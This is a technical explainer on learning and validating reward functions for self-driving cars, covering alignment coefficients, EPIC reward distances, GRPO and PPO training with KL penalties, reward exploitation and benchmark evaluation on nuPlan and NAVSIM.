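The driving example has four options. A safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches most people's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

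That coefficient seems fairly good, even though the reward accepts a crash on one trip in ten. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so an engineer should also read the list of disagreements.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. The task was a small grid game, and the rankings came from the game's true score rather than a person, so the benefit for driving could be smaller.

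The trajectory alignment coefficient doesn't require knowing the true reward, unlike most measures. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them. Engineers need to keep some comparisons out of training, because those used to train a reward can't serve as an independent check on it.

### Further checks for learned rewards

Held-out comparisons are most useful when they come from drivers and cities not in the training data. Suppose a reward agrees with raters on 85% of 400 pairs from familiar cities and 75% of 400 pairs from a new one. If the pairs are independent, the 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it is probably real. The margin would be wider if many pairs came from the same few drives. The test should also include a simple rule as a baseline, since always choosing the human path did better than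 DriveCritic on its full test set.

Logs contain few bad drives, but an engineer can make some by altering good ones. She might move a path 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres closer to a cyclist, or delay the braking by half a second and then a full second. Each change should lower the reward, and larger changes should lower it more. Harmless edits, such as slight smoothing, are useful too. If they lower the reward as much as the dangerous ones do, the network may only have learned to tell recorded paths from altered ones, as happened in one of DriveIRL's tests.

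An engineer can estimate how a neural reward weighs its features by changing one feature at a time. Suppose that in one scene, cutting the room left for a cyclist from 1.5 to 1.4 metres lowers the reward by 0.06, while an extra metre of progress raises it by 0.02. Then 3 metres of progress offset the loss of 10 centimetres of room, and the engineer can judge whether that trade-off is acceptable. She has to repeat the test in many scenes because the network's trade-offs vary. She also has to keep the changes small, since features such as speed and progress normally move together and a large change to only one may describe an impossible drive.

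Sensor noise can reverse a ranking even if the reward function is sound. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.4 in reward, and realistic position errors give each score a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, and the worse candidate scores higher about 29% of the time. Scoring the same drive many times with simulated errors shows how large this effect is. This test matters most for rewards that use acceleration or jerk, because small position errors become large errors in those features.

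Unfamiliar objects are harder to test for. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that encounters lava for the first time. Its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava. For a car, the equivalent might be a scooter falling off a lorry. An engineer can train several reward networks on the same data from different random starting points and look for scenes where their scores disagree widely. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reward is reliable, since all the networks may make the same mistake.

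### Distances between reward functions

Two reward functions can look different but favour the same driving, like rewards A and B for passing a cyclist, which differed only by a potential. Comparing their raw numbers would be misleading. Gleave and colleagues therefore developed a distance called EPIC that ignores potentials and scale. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

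The capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions, and E is the average over them. A potential in situation s changes R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of driving, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

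Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where the true reward was known. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one using three samples of movement, then trained new policies with the learned rewards. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. They also designed a faulty reward, Mirage, which matches the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

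| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

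The Mirage row matters most for driving. Mirage looked almost perfect on expert movement because experts never went near the remote spot. Logs of competent driving have the same weakness, so the sample also needs poor driving and unusual situations. A reward can also fail to train new policies even when the policy trained alongside it does well. The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed.

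EPIC also guarantees that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose by training on the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a distance of 0.05 allows a loss of roughly 80 times the reward's typical size per step, while the total return of a whole drive is only about 100 times that size. The guarantee is weaker still if the sample under-represents what the trained policies do.

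Driving has no true reward to measure a learned one against, but engineers can compare rewards learned by different methods or from different cities. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right, though rewards learned from the same faulty tracking data could all be wrong. Disagreements between rewards may be more useful, because they show which drives to ask people to rank.

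*STARC* (2023), a general framework for such distances, notes that EPIC draws S and S′ independently. In practice, a driving network would then have to rate a car that is on a motorway at one moment and in a side street a tenth of a second later, and its score would mean little. Correlating the returns of complete drives avoids such jumps, but potentials can distort the correlation unless the drives share their start and end states.

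### What trial and error does to a reward

When a trained policy behaves badly, the obvious response is to adjust the reward and train again. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had done this. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a recent example, in which one version of the reward made the car stop too early. After the thresholds were lowered, the policy avoided the penalty altogether and learned to break traffic rules.

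Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the effects of such tuning in a small grid game where an agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did in the game. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.12. Agents trained with one of the rewards averaged a total of roughly 13,000 hunger-free steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99, and 94,000 with 0.8. For 107 rewards tested with four learning algorithms, the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

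Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for the game. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. All these results come from one simple game, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown. However, a driving reward has many more settings to overfit.

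The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores add up. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent could earn the most by staying at the water and drinking forever. Learned rewards could have the same fault. If raters score single moments of driving and a policy is then trained to maximise the sum, the policy may prolong highly rated moments in ways no rater intended.

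Learning a reward doesn't eliminate the need for trial and error either, because researchers still set some numbers by hand, such as Huang and colleagues' collision penalty. An engineer who sets them should record every version she tried, and test the final one with a second algorithm and on data not used to choose it.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
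| A crash halfway returns more than staying parked | Collision penalty too small compared with progress | Calculate the kilometres per crash that the reward accepts |
| Staying parked returns more than any real trip | No reward for progress, or predicted risk too high | Score a slow, safe drive that reaches the destination |
| Driving in circles keeps adding points | Points for behaviour instead of outcomes | Score one full loop and find the term that grows |
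| Good agreement with raters in familiar cities, poor agreement in a new one | Local habits or road layouts in the training data | Test new drivers in a familiar city |
| Harmless edits to a human path lower its score sharply | The network has learned to recognise recorded paths | Replace the human path with the closest generated one |
| The score stays the same as a path moves towards a cyclist | Missing feature, or no bad examples in training | Change only the distance to the cyclist, in many scenes |
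| Small position errors reverse the ranking | Heavy dependence on acceleration or jerk | Smooth the positions, or remove those features, and score again |
| Two rewards agree on expert driving but not on mixed driving | The logs don't cover the situations where they differ | Ask people to rank the drives on which they disagree |
| The reward works with only one learning algorithm | Tuning by trial and error | Train with another algorithm and another discount factor |

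## Training a driving agent with the learned reward

A reward function that passes every check still contains errors, and reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, even when that reward comes from an error. The harm these errors cause depends partly on where the policy is trained and how far it is allowed to deviate from human driving.

### Where the policy practises

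A policy can't learn by crashing on public roads, so developers train it in simulation, usually in scenes from recorded drives. Once the simulated car does something the human driver didn't, the simulator needs a rule for how other road users move.

Log replay is the rule that needs the least computation, but replayed traffic can run into a car that brakes earlier than the human did. Road users who enter the recording late can also appear on top of a car that has left the human's path, as *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, explains. Xiaomi's simulator therefore adds late arrivals only while the car is within 5 metres of the human's recorded position and about 20 degrees of the recorded heading. As a result, a policy that drives differently from the human probably practises on emptier roads.

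Some researchers choose log replay deliberately. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2026) rewards a policy for staying close to the human's recorded path, which is no longer a sensible target once other drivers react to the car.

In reactive traffic, a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles. They slow down for the car but never misjudge a gap or swerve. In Xiaomi's simulator, pedestrians still repeat their recorded motion. To add danger, the simulator marks 3% of the vehicles ahead of the car at the start. Each marked vehicle then has a 5% chance of emergency braking every 0.2 seconds, so nearly all the marked vehicles brake at some point in a 22-second drive.

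In self-play, the policy also controls other vehicles, which makes the traffic more responsive but means those vehicles drive the same way the policy does. Xiaomi uses self-play to train the policy in its test cars, although it barely helped on nuPlan. *DriveZero* attributes this to nuPlan's traffic, which follows the Intelligent Driver Model, so interacting more naturally brings no benefit there.

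A policy that drives from camera images also needs a simulator that can produce them. RAD (2025) trained such a policy by reinforcement learning in scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. The simulated images look realistic near the recorded route but develop visual faults further away. A reward model trained on real camera images would also have to score these flawed images.

The remaining option is a learned world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way collided less and completed more scenarios in closed-loop simulation than existing planners. But the policy can learn to exploit errors in the world model as well as errors in the reward. For example, if the network wrongly predicts that other drivers will always open a gap, the policy can learn to rely on that.

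### What World Engine gained from closed-loop practice

In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of further training on the same starting policy. They first trained the policy by imitation on about half of NAVSIM's training scenes, then found 5,340 scenes where its planned path hit something or left the road. They rebuilt these scenes with Gaussian splatting and used a generative network to vary the traffic, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in. They then trained the policy with a hand-written reward for safety, progress and comfort.

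The table shows closed-loop results on difficult test scenes. A policy passes a scene if it drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Practice after imitation | Scenes passed | Progress score | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Logs of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
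| Closed-loop driving in difficult scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic variations | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Reinforcement learning on fixed logs did not raise the pass rate, even when the logs contained difficult scenes. Closed-loop driving raised both the pass rate and progress. Synthetic replays produced nearly as many passes as the full method, but progress fell by 30%. A car can pass a four-second test by slowing down, so the pass rate alone would have made this policy look much better than it was. The generated traffic also seems to have made the policy more cautious, since it raised the pass rate by 11 points but cut the progress score by 9.

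The policy with the full training also beat one that had imitated twice as many recorded scenes. *World Engine* equates the closed-loop gain to having about ten times more data in its main text, and 14 times in a figure caption. Both numbers are extrapolated well beyond the data that Li and colleagues had, so only the factor of two was measured.

### From scores to a better policy

Many driving projects now use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang and colleagues list among the methods that driving research took from language models. The policy generates several paths for one scene, and the reward function scores each of them. The *advantage* of path i measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

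A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four paths earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the differences from the mean are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. The mean of their squares is 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Training then raises the probability of paths with positive advantages and lowers that of paths with negative ones. If the policy started with a 25% probability for each path, one fairly large step might change these to about 34%, 24%, 24% and 17%. The two middle probabilities fall slightly only because all four have to add up to 1.

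If all four paths in a scene get the same reward, their advantages are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from that scene. This happens on an empty road where every path is faultless, and in a scene so hard that every path crashes and has a PDMS of 0. Ties are common when a reward has few possible values, so such a reward wastes many scenes. World Engine wastes fewer by concentrating on moments when the policy fails or nearly fails.

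Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify errors in a learned reward. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce the same advantages as the example above. If the reward model's errors are about 0.02, these differences may be noise, but they change the policy as much as real differences would.

However, subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every path in a scene, so even scores like DriveIRL's, which have no common scale across scenes, could train a policy. This works only if all paths in a group start from the same moment and each path gets a single score, not a sum of scores from different scenes along the way.

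Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network called a critic to predict the return from each situation. The advantage is then how much better an action turns out than the critic predicted. PPO also clips its updates. In Xiaomi's version, it stops reinforcing an action with a positive advantage within a round once the action's probability has risen by 20%, for example when a path goes from 25% to 30%.

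### Keeping the policy near human driving

Clipping limits each round of training, but many small changes can still add up. World Engine therefore subtracts a penalty for the total distance from the imitation-trained policy. The training objective is

expected return − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the imitation-trained policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's choices. It is 0 when the two policies match and about 0.03 for the update in the four-path example.

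For a single choice of path, the best policy under this objective gives each path a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) exp(R(τ)/λ), as in direct preference optimisation. Suppose the imitation-trained policy divides 99.9% of its probability equally among the four paths above and gives the remaining 0.1% to a fifth, which passes between a cyclist and a parked van. The fifth path should get a reward of 0, but the reward model has never trained on anything like it and predicts 1.2.

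| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Probability of the best ordinary path | Probability of squeezing through | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained policy | 25% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 15% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 92% | 1.17 | 0.06 |

The policy barely changes under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it nearly always takes the path that squeezes through, even though the reward model scored the other four paths correctly. As the penalty weakens, the predicted reward rises with each row of the table while the true reward falls sharply.

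The penalty also doesn't depend on how dangerous a change is. Moving half a metre towards a cyclist can change the probabilities as much as moving half a metre away, and the penalty is then the same. Li and colleagues therefore use ordinary driving as a second anchor. For a production system from Huawei, they mixed 1 million generated clips with 5 million clips of common driving, so generated scenes made up 17% of the total. This is close to the 20% share of takeovers that worked best for TakeVLA.

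*World Engine* reports that several rounds of training destabilised the smaller research policy. Li and colleagues suspect that its 58 million parameters were too few for it to learn new corrections without disrupting what it had already learned.

### Reward exploitation

The squeezing path is an example of reward exploitation, in which a policy gains reward through errors in the reward function rather than by driving better. Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter because it moves the policy towards paths with high predicted rewards. Some of these paths are bad but score highly because the reward model was not trained on similar ones. This is a likely reason the takeover scorer of Ren and colleagues worked less well when they optimised the planner through it than when they used it to choose from a fixed list.

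Several signs can reveal the problem before a road test does:

- The predicted reward keeps rising while people's ratings, or a measure left out of training, level off or fall.
- One component of the score improves at the expense of another, as when IRL-VLA's policy gained progress but lost points for collisions and road edges.
- The policy's paths move away from the reward model's training data, and separately trained reward models disagree about them more often.
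- The improvement disappears in another simulator.

The most direct remedy is to have people or rules score new paths from the current policy every few rounds, and retrain the reward model with them. If the reward model learned to give the squeezing path its true reward of 0, the weakest penalty in the table would become the best choice. With that penalty, the policy would take the best ordinary path 96% of the time and earn an average true reward of 0.79. A more accurate reward therefore lets the policy move further from human driving. Adversarial IRL updates its reward every round without needing people or rules to score paths, but its labels only indicate whether a human or the policy was driving.

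Another remedy is to keep the policy in situations where the learned reward is valid. Canevaro and colleagues end a simulated drive with a fixed penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the human driver's path.

Hard safety checks can also stop a path from earning a high reward. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, 2026) encourages a policy to try unfamiliar paths but uses a safety gate to separate the safe ones from the reckless ones. A threshold of 0.9 gave the best PDMS. Such a gate works only for dangers that its safety score measures, so it wouldn't stop a policy from exploiting an error in the comfort score, for example.

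Choosing the highest-scoring of many actions after training carries the same risk on a smaller scale. If 64 equally good actions have scores with random errors, the highest score is on average about 2.3 standard deviations too high. Xiaomi's policy can compare its usual action with 63 alternatives by simulating one second of driving for each. It switches only if an alternative scores at least 0.03 higher. On nuPlan, this search raised the average score from 93.01 to 93.57.

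Reporting each component separately makes the trade-offs visible, though it doesn't prevent exploitation. In World Engine's results, only the progress column shows that the synthetic replays produced a much slower car.

### The case for a hand-written reward

The strongest policies on nuPlan were trained with hand-written rewards rather than rewards learned from people. Gigaflow and CaRL, both from 2025, and Xiaomi's policy all combine such rewards with large amounts of simulation. Xiaomi's policy starts from random behaviour and never imitates a human. The logs supply only the opening scenes, the traffic and the destinations.

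Xiaomi's reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is the penalty for a serious failure, which is −1 for a collision and starts from a base of −2 for leaving the road. The value of d is 1 if the failure ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six q terms are scores between 0 and 1 for crossing lanes, staying near the lane centre, avoiding the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because these scores are multiplied, a 0 in any one makes the product 0, however high the others are. Dividing by 110 spreads a maximum of 1 point over the 110 steps of a drive.

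This reward does badly on the risk check of Knox and colleagues. Ignoring discounting, a perfect drive earns 1.5 points, a crash halfway earns −0.5, and a car parked neatly in its lane can earn 1, so driving earns more on average than parking even if almost a quarter of the 22-second drives end in a crash. Yet the trained policy had a collision score of 99.8 out of 100 when Xiaomi tested it on NAVSIM. An unrealistic crash penalty does little harm when a policy can avoid nearly every crash without giving up much else. The unrealistic penalty would matter more in dense traffic, where waiting for a safe gap can take a long time.

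Hand-written rewards also take little compute. Xiaomi's training ran through about 52 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 330 years of driving, in 21 hours on 96 processors. Running a reward network on camera images at every step would have been far slower.

The table compares the resulting policy, including its search, with replays of the recorded human on nuPlan's closed-loop score.

| Test set | Human, replayed traffic | Xiaomi's policy, replayed traffic | Human, reactive traffic | Xiaomi's policy, reactive traffic |
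|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 91.1 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 95.9 | 75.9 | 95.1 |

The policy beats the human in every column, averaging 93.57 against 83.1. But most of that lead comes from reactive traffic, where the comparison is unfair because the simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic, while the human's car repeats a path chosen for the original situation. In replayed traffic, where the path still fits, the average lead is 3 points, or 2 without the search.

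The nuPlan score is itself rule-based, combining progress, safety, compliance with traffic rules and comfort. Xiaomi's reward measures much of the same. The rule-based PDM-Closed scores 92.1 on Val14 in reactive traffic, while the best imitation planner in *DriveZero*'s comparison scores 83.3. A high score is good evidence that a policy follows nuPlan's rules, but much weaker evidence that passengers would prefer its driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitates on a clear road while Xiaomi's planner drives on, but the human may have had a reason that the log doesn't record.

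Researchers also disagree about how much work a good hand-written reward takes. The CaRL paper calls its rewards "simple" in its full title, and *DriveZero* describes them the same way. Canevaro and colleagues call CaRL's reward heavily engineered, and say Gigaflow's is simpler but needs extremely large simulations. Motional's version of Gigaflow drove uncomfortably in the comparison with TreeIRL, which suggests that comfort may be harder to specify than safety.

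Xiaomi's experiments with a camera-based planner also suggest that human driving is still a good source of training data. The planner learned to reproduce paths generated by the reinforcement-learned policy. With one generated path per scene, its PDMS was 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 of the same planner trained on human paths. It reached 94.4 only when Xiaomi added paths that the policy generated to other destinations from the same starting point. The advantage came from having more examples than a human recording can provide, rather than from having better examples.

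### Experiments that change only the reward

Comparing Xiaomi's policy with one that learned from human driving doesn't isolate the reward, because the networks, simulators and amounts of practice all differ. Canevaro and colleagues come closer by training the same small network in several ways on nuPlan. Their own reward has a position term and a speed term, and the position term is

exp(−α × distance from the human / distance the human covered in that step)

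The division allows larger errors at higher speeds. With α = 1 and ten simulator steps per second, a half-metre error gives a reward of exp(−0.25) = 0.78 at 20 m/s, but only exp(−2.5) = 0.08 at 2 m/s.

| Training method | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Imitation combined with a safety reward | 77.2 | 78.1 |
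| Distance reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Distance reward without the speed term | 87.4 | 84.9 |
| Distance reward without the exponential | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| Distance reward using raw distance | 50.5 | 47.6 |

The last four rows differ only in the reward. Each reward encourages the agent to stay close to the same human path, but using the raw distance lowers the score by about 40 points. The form of a reward can therefore matter as much as its source, and a comparison between learned and hand-written rewards is fair only if both are in a form that suits the training algorithm.

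The adversarial IRL result is the closest thing here to a test of a learned reward, and it is poor. The method remained unstable on nuPlan despite two standard stabilizing techniques. In a simple motorway simulator, it did nearly as well as the distance reward but needed three times as many training steps. The nuPlan result is evidence against adversarial training at that scale, at least as carried out by researchers with a rival method, but it is not much evidence about rewards learned from ratings or takeovers.

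The distance reward can't replace a learned one either, because it needs a recording of a human driving in the same scene the policy is training in, and it penalizes every departure from the human's path, whether good or bad.

DriveReward's experiments also changed only the reward, but they compared a set of rules with a learned copy of those rules. None of these experiments compares a reward learned from human preferences with a carefully hand-written one by training the same policy in closed loop on each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that World Engine's hand-written reward may miss some of what people want from a driver, and they suggest learned rewards as future work.

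### Judging the trained agent

Yang and colleagues say the main difficulties in evaluating these policies are saturated benchmarks, coarse closed-loop measures and too few tests on real vehicles. NAVSIM is an example of a saturated benchmark. The table compares DrivoR, which was trained with extra simulated scenes, to two versions of Xiaomi's camera-based planner. HUGSIM is a closed-loop benchmark that uses scenes reconstructed from several driving datasets.

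| Planner | NAVSIM, PDMS | NAVSIM hard scenes, EPDMS | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR with extra scenes | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero with extra scenes | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |

All three planners score within 0.7 points of each other on PDMS, but the best and worst differ by 8.5 points on HUGSIM. The order of the first two also reverses on the hard scenes, so a small lead on PDMS is a poor guide to how a planner will do elsewhere. The planners also choose their paths using predicted PDMS components, so the benchmark measures what they were trained to predict.

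*DriveZero* presents its planner, which scored 95.3, as the first camera-based planner to beat the human driver's score of 94.8. The planner scores higher because it covers more distance, with a progress score of 92.5 against the human's 87.5. However, it leaves the drivable area in 0.6% of scenes, or about 73 of the 12,146 in the test. The recorded human never does, because NAVSIM excludes scenes with poor human driving.

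Closed-loop tests catch more errors, but their results depend on the simulator's traffic and on what counts as success. World Engine's production tests used Huawei's simulator and a policy that had already trained on 80,000 hours of driving. Further training reduced collisions in rare cut-ins by 45.5%, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare interactions by 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes by 13.2%. The improvement in ordinary scenes is reassuring because the extra training concentrated on rare ones. It is hard to judge from percentages alone how certain these reductions are, because a 45.5% fall could be from 11 collisions to 6 or from 110 to 60.

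Li and colleagues also tested the Huawei system on about 200 kilometres of motorways and city streets in Shanghai. The safety driver never had to intervene with the retrained policy, and intervened once with the original policy, when it failed to slow for a car merging into its lane. This is very weak evidence of an improvement. If both policies needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, either would have a 37% chance of finishing without any. A clean run of 200 kilometres is also compatible with a true rate of one intervention every 67 kilometres.

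Road tests can't be used to rank the systems either, because the routes, the traffic and the safety drivers' readiness to step in all differed. TreeIRL had 15 safety takeovers in 268 miles in Las Vegas, World Engine had none in 200 kilometres in Shanghai, and Xiaomi has shown a video of its policy on a crowded street but hasn't published an intervention rate. A fair test would alternate the policies in the same car on the same routes, without telling the safety driver which one was active. Each policy would have to drive roughly 10,000 kilometres for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from one intervention per 200 kilometres to one per 400.
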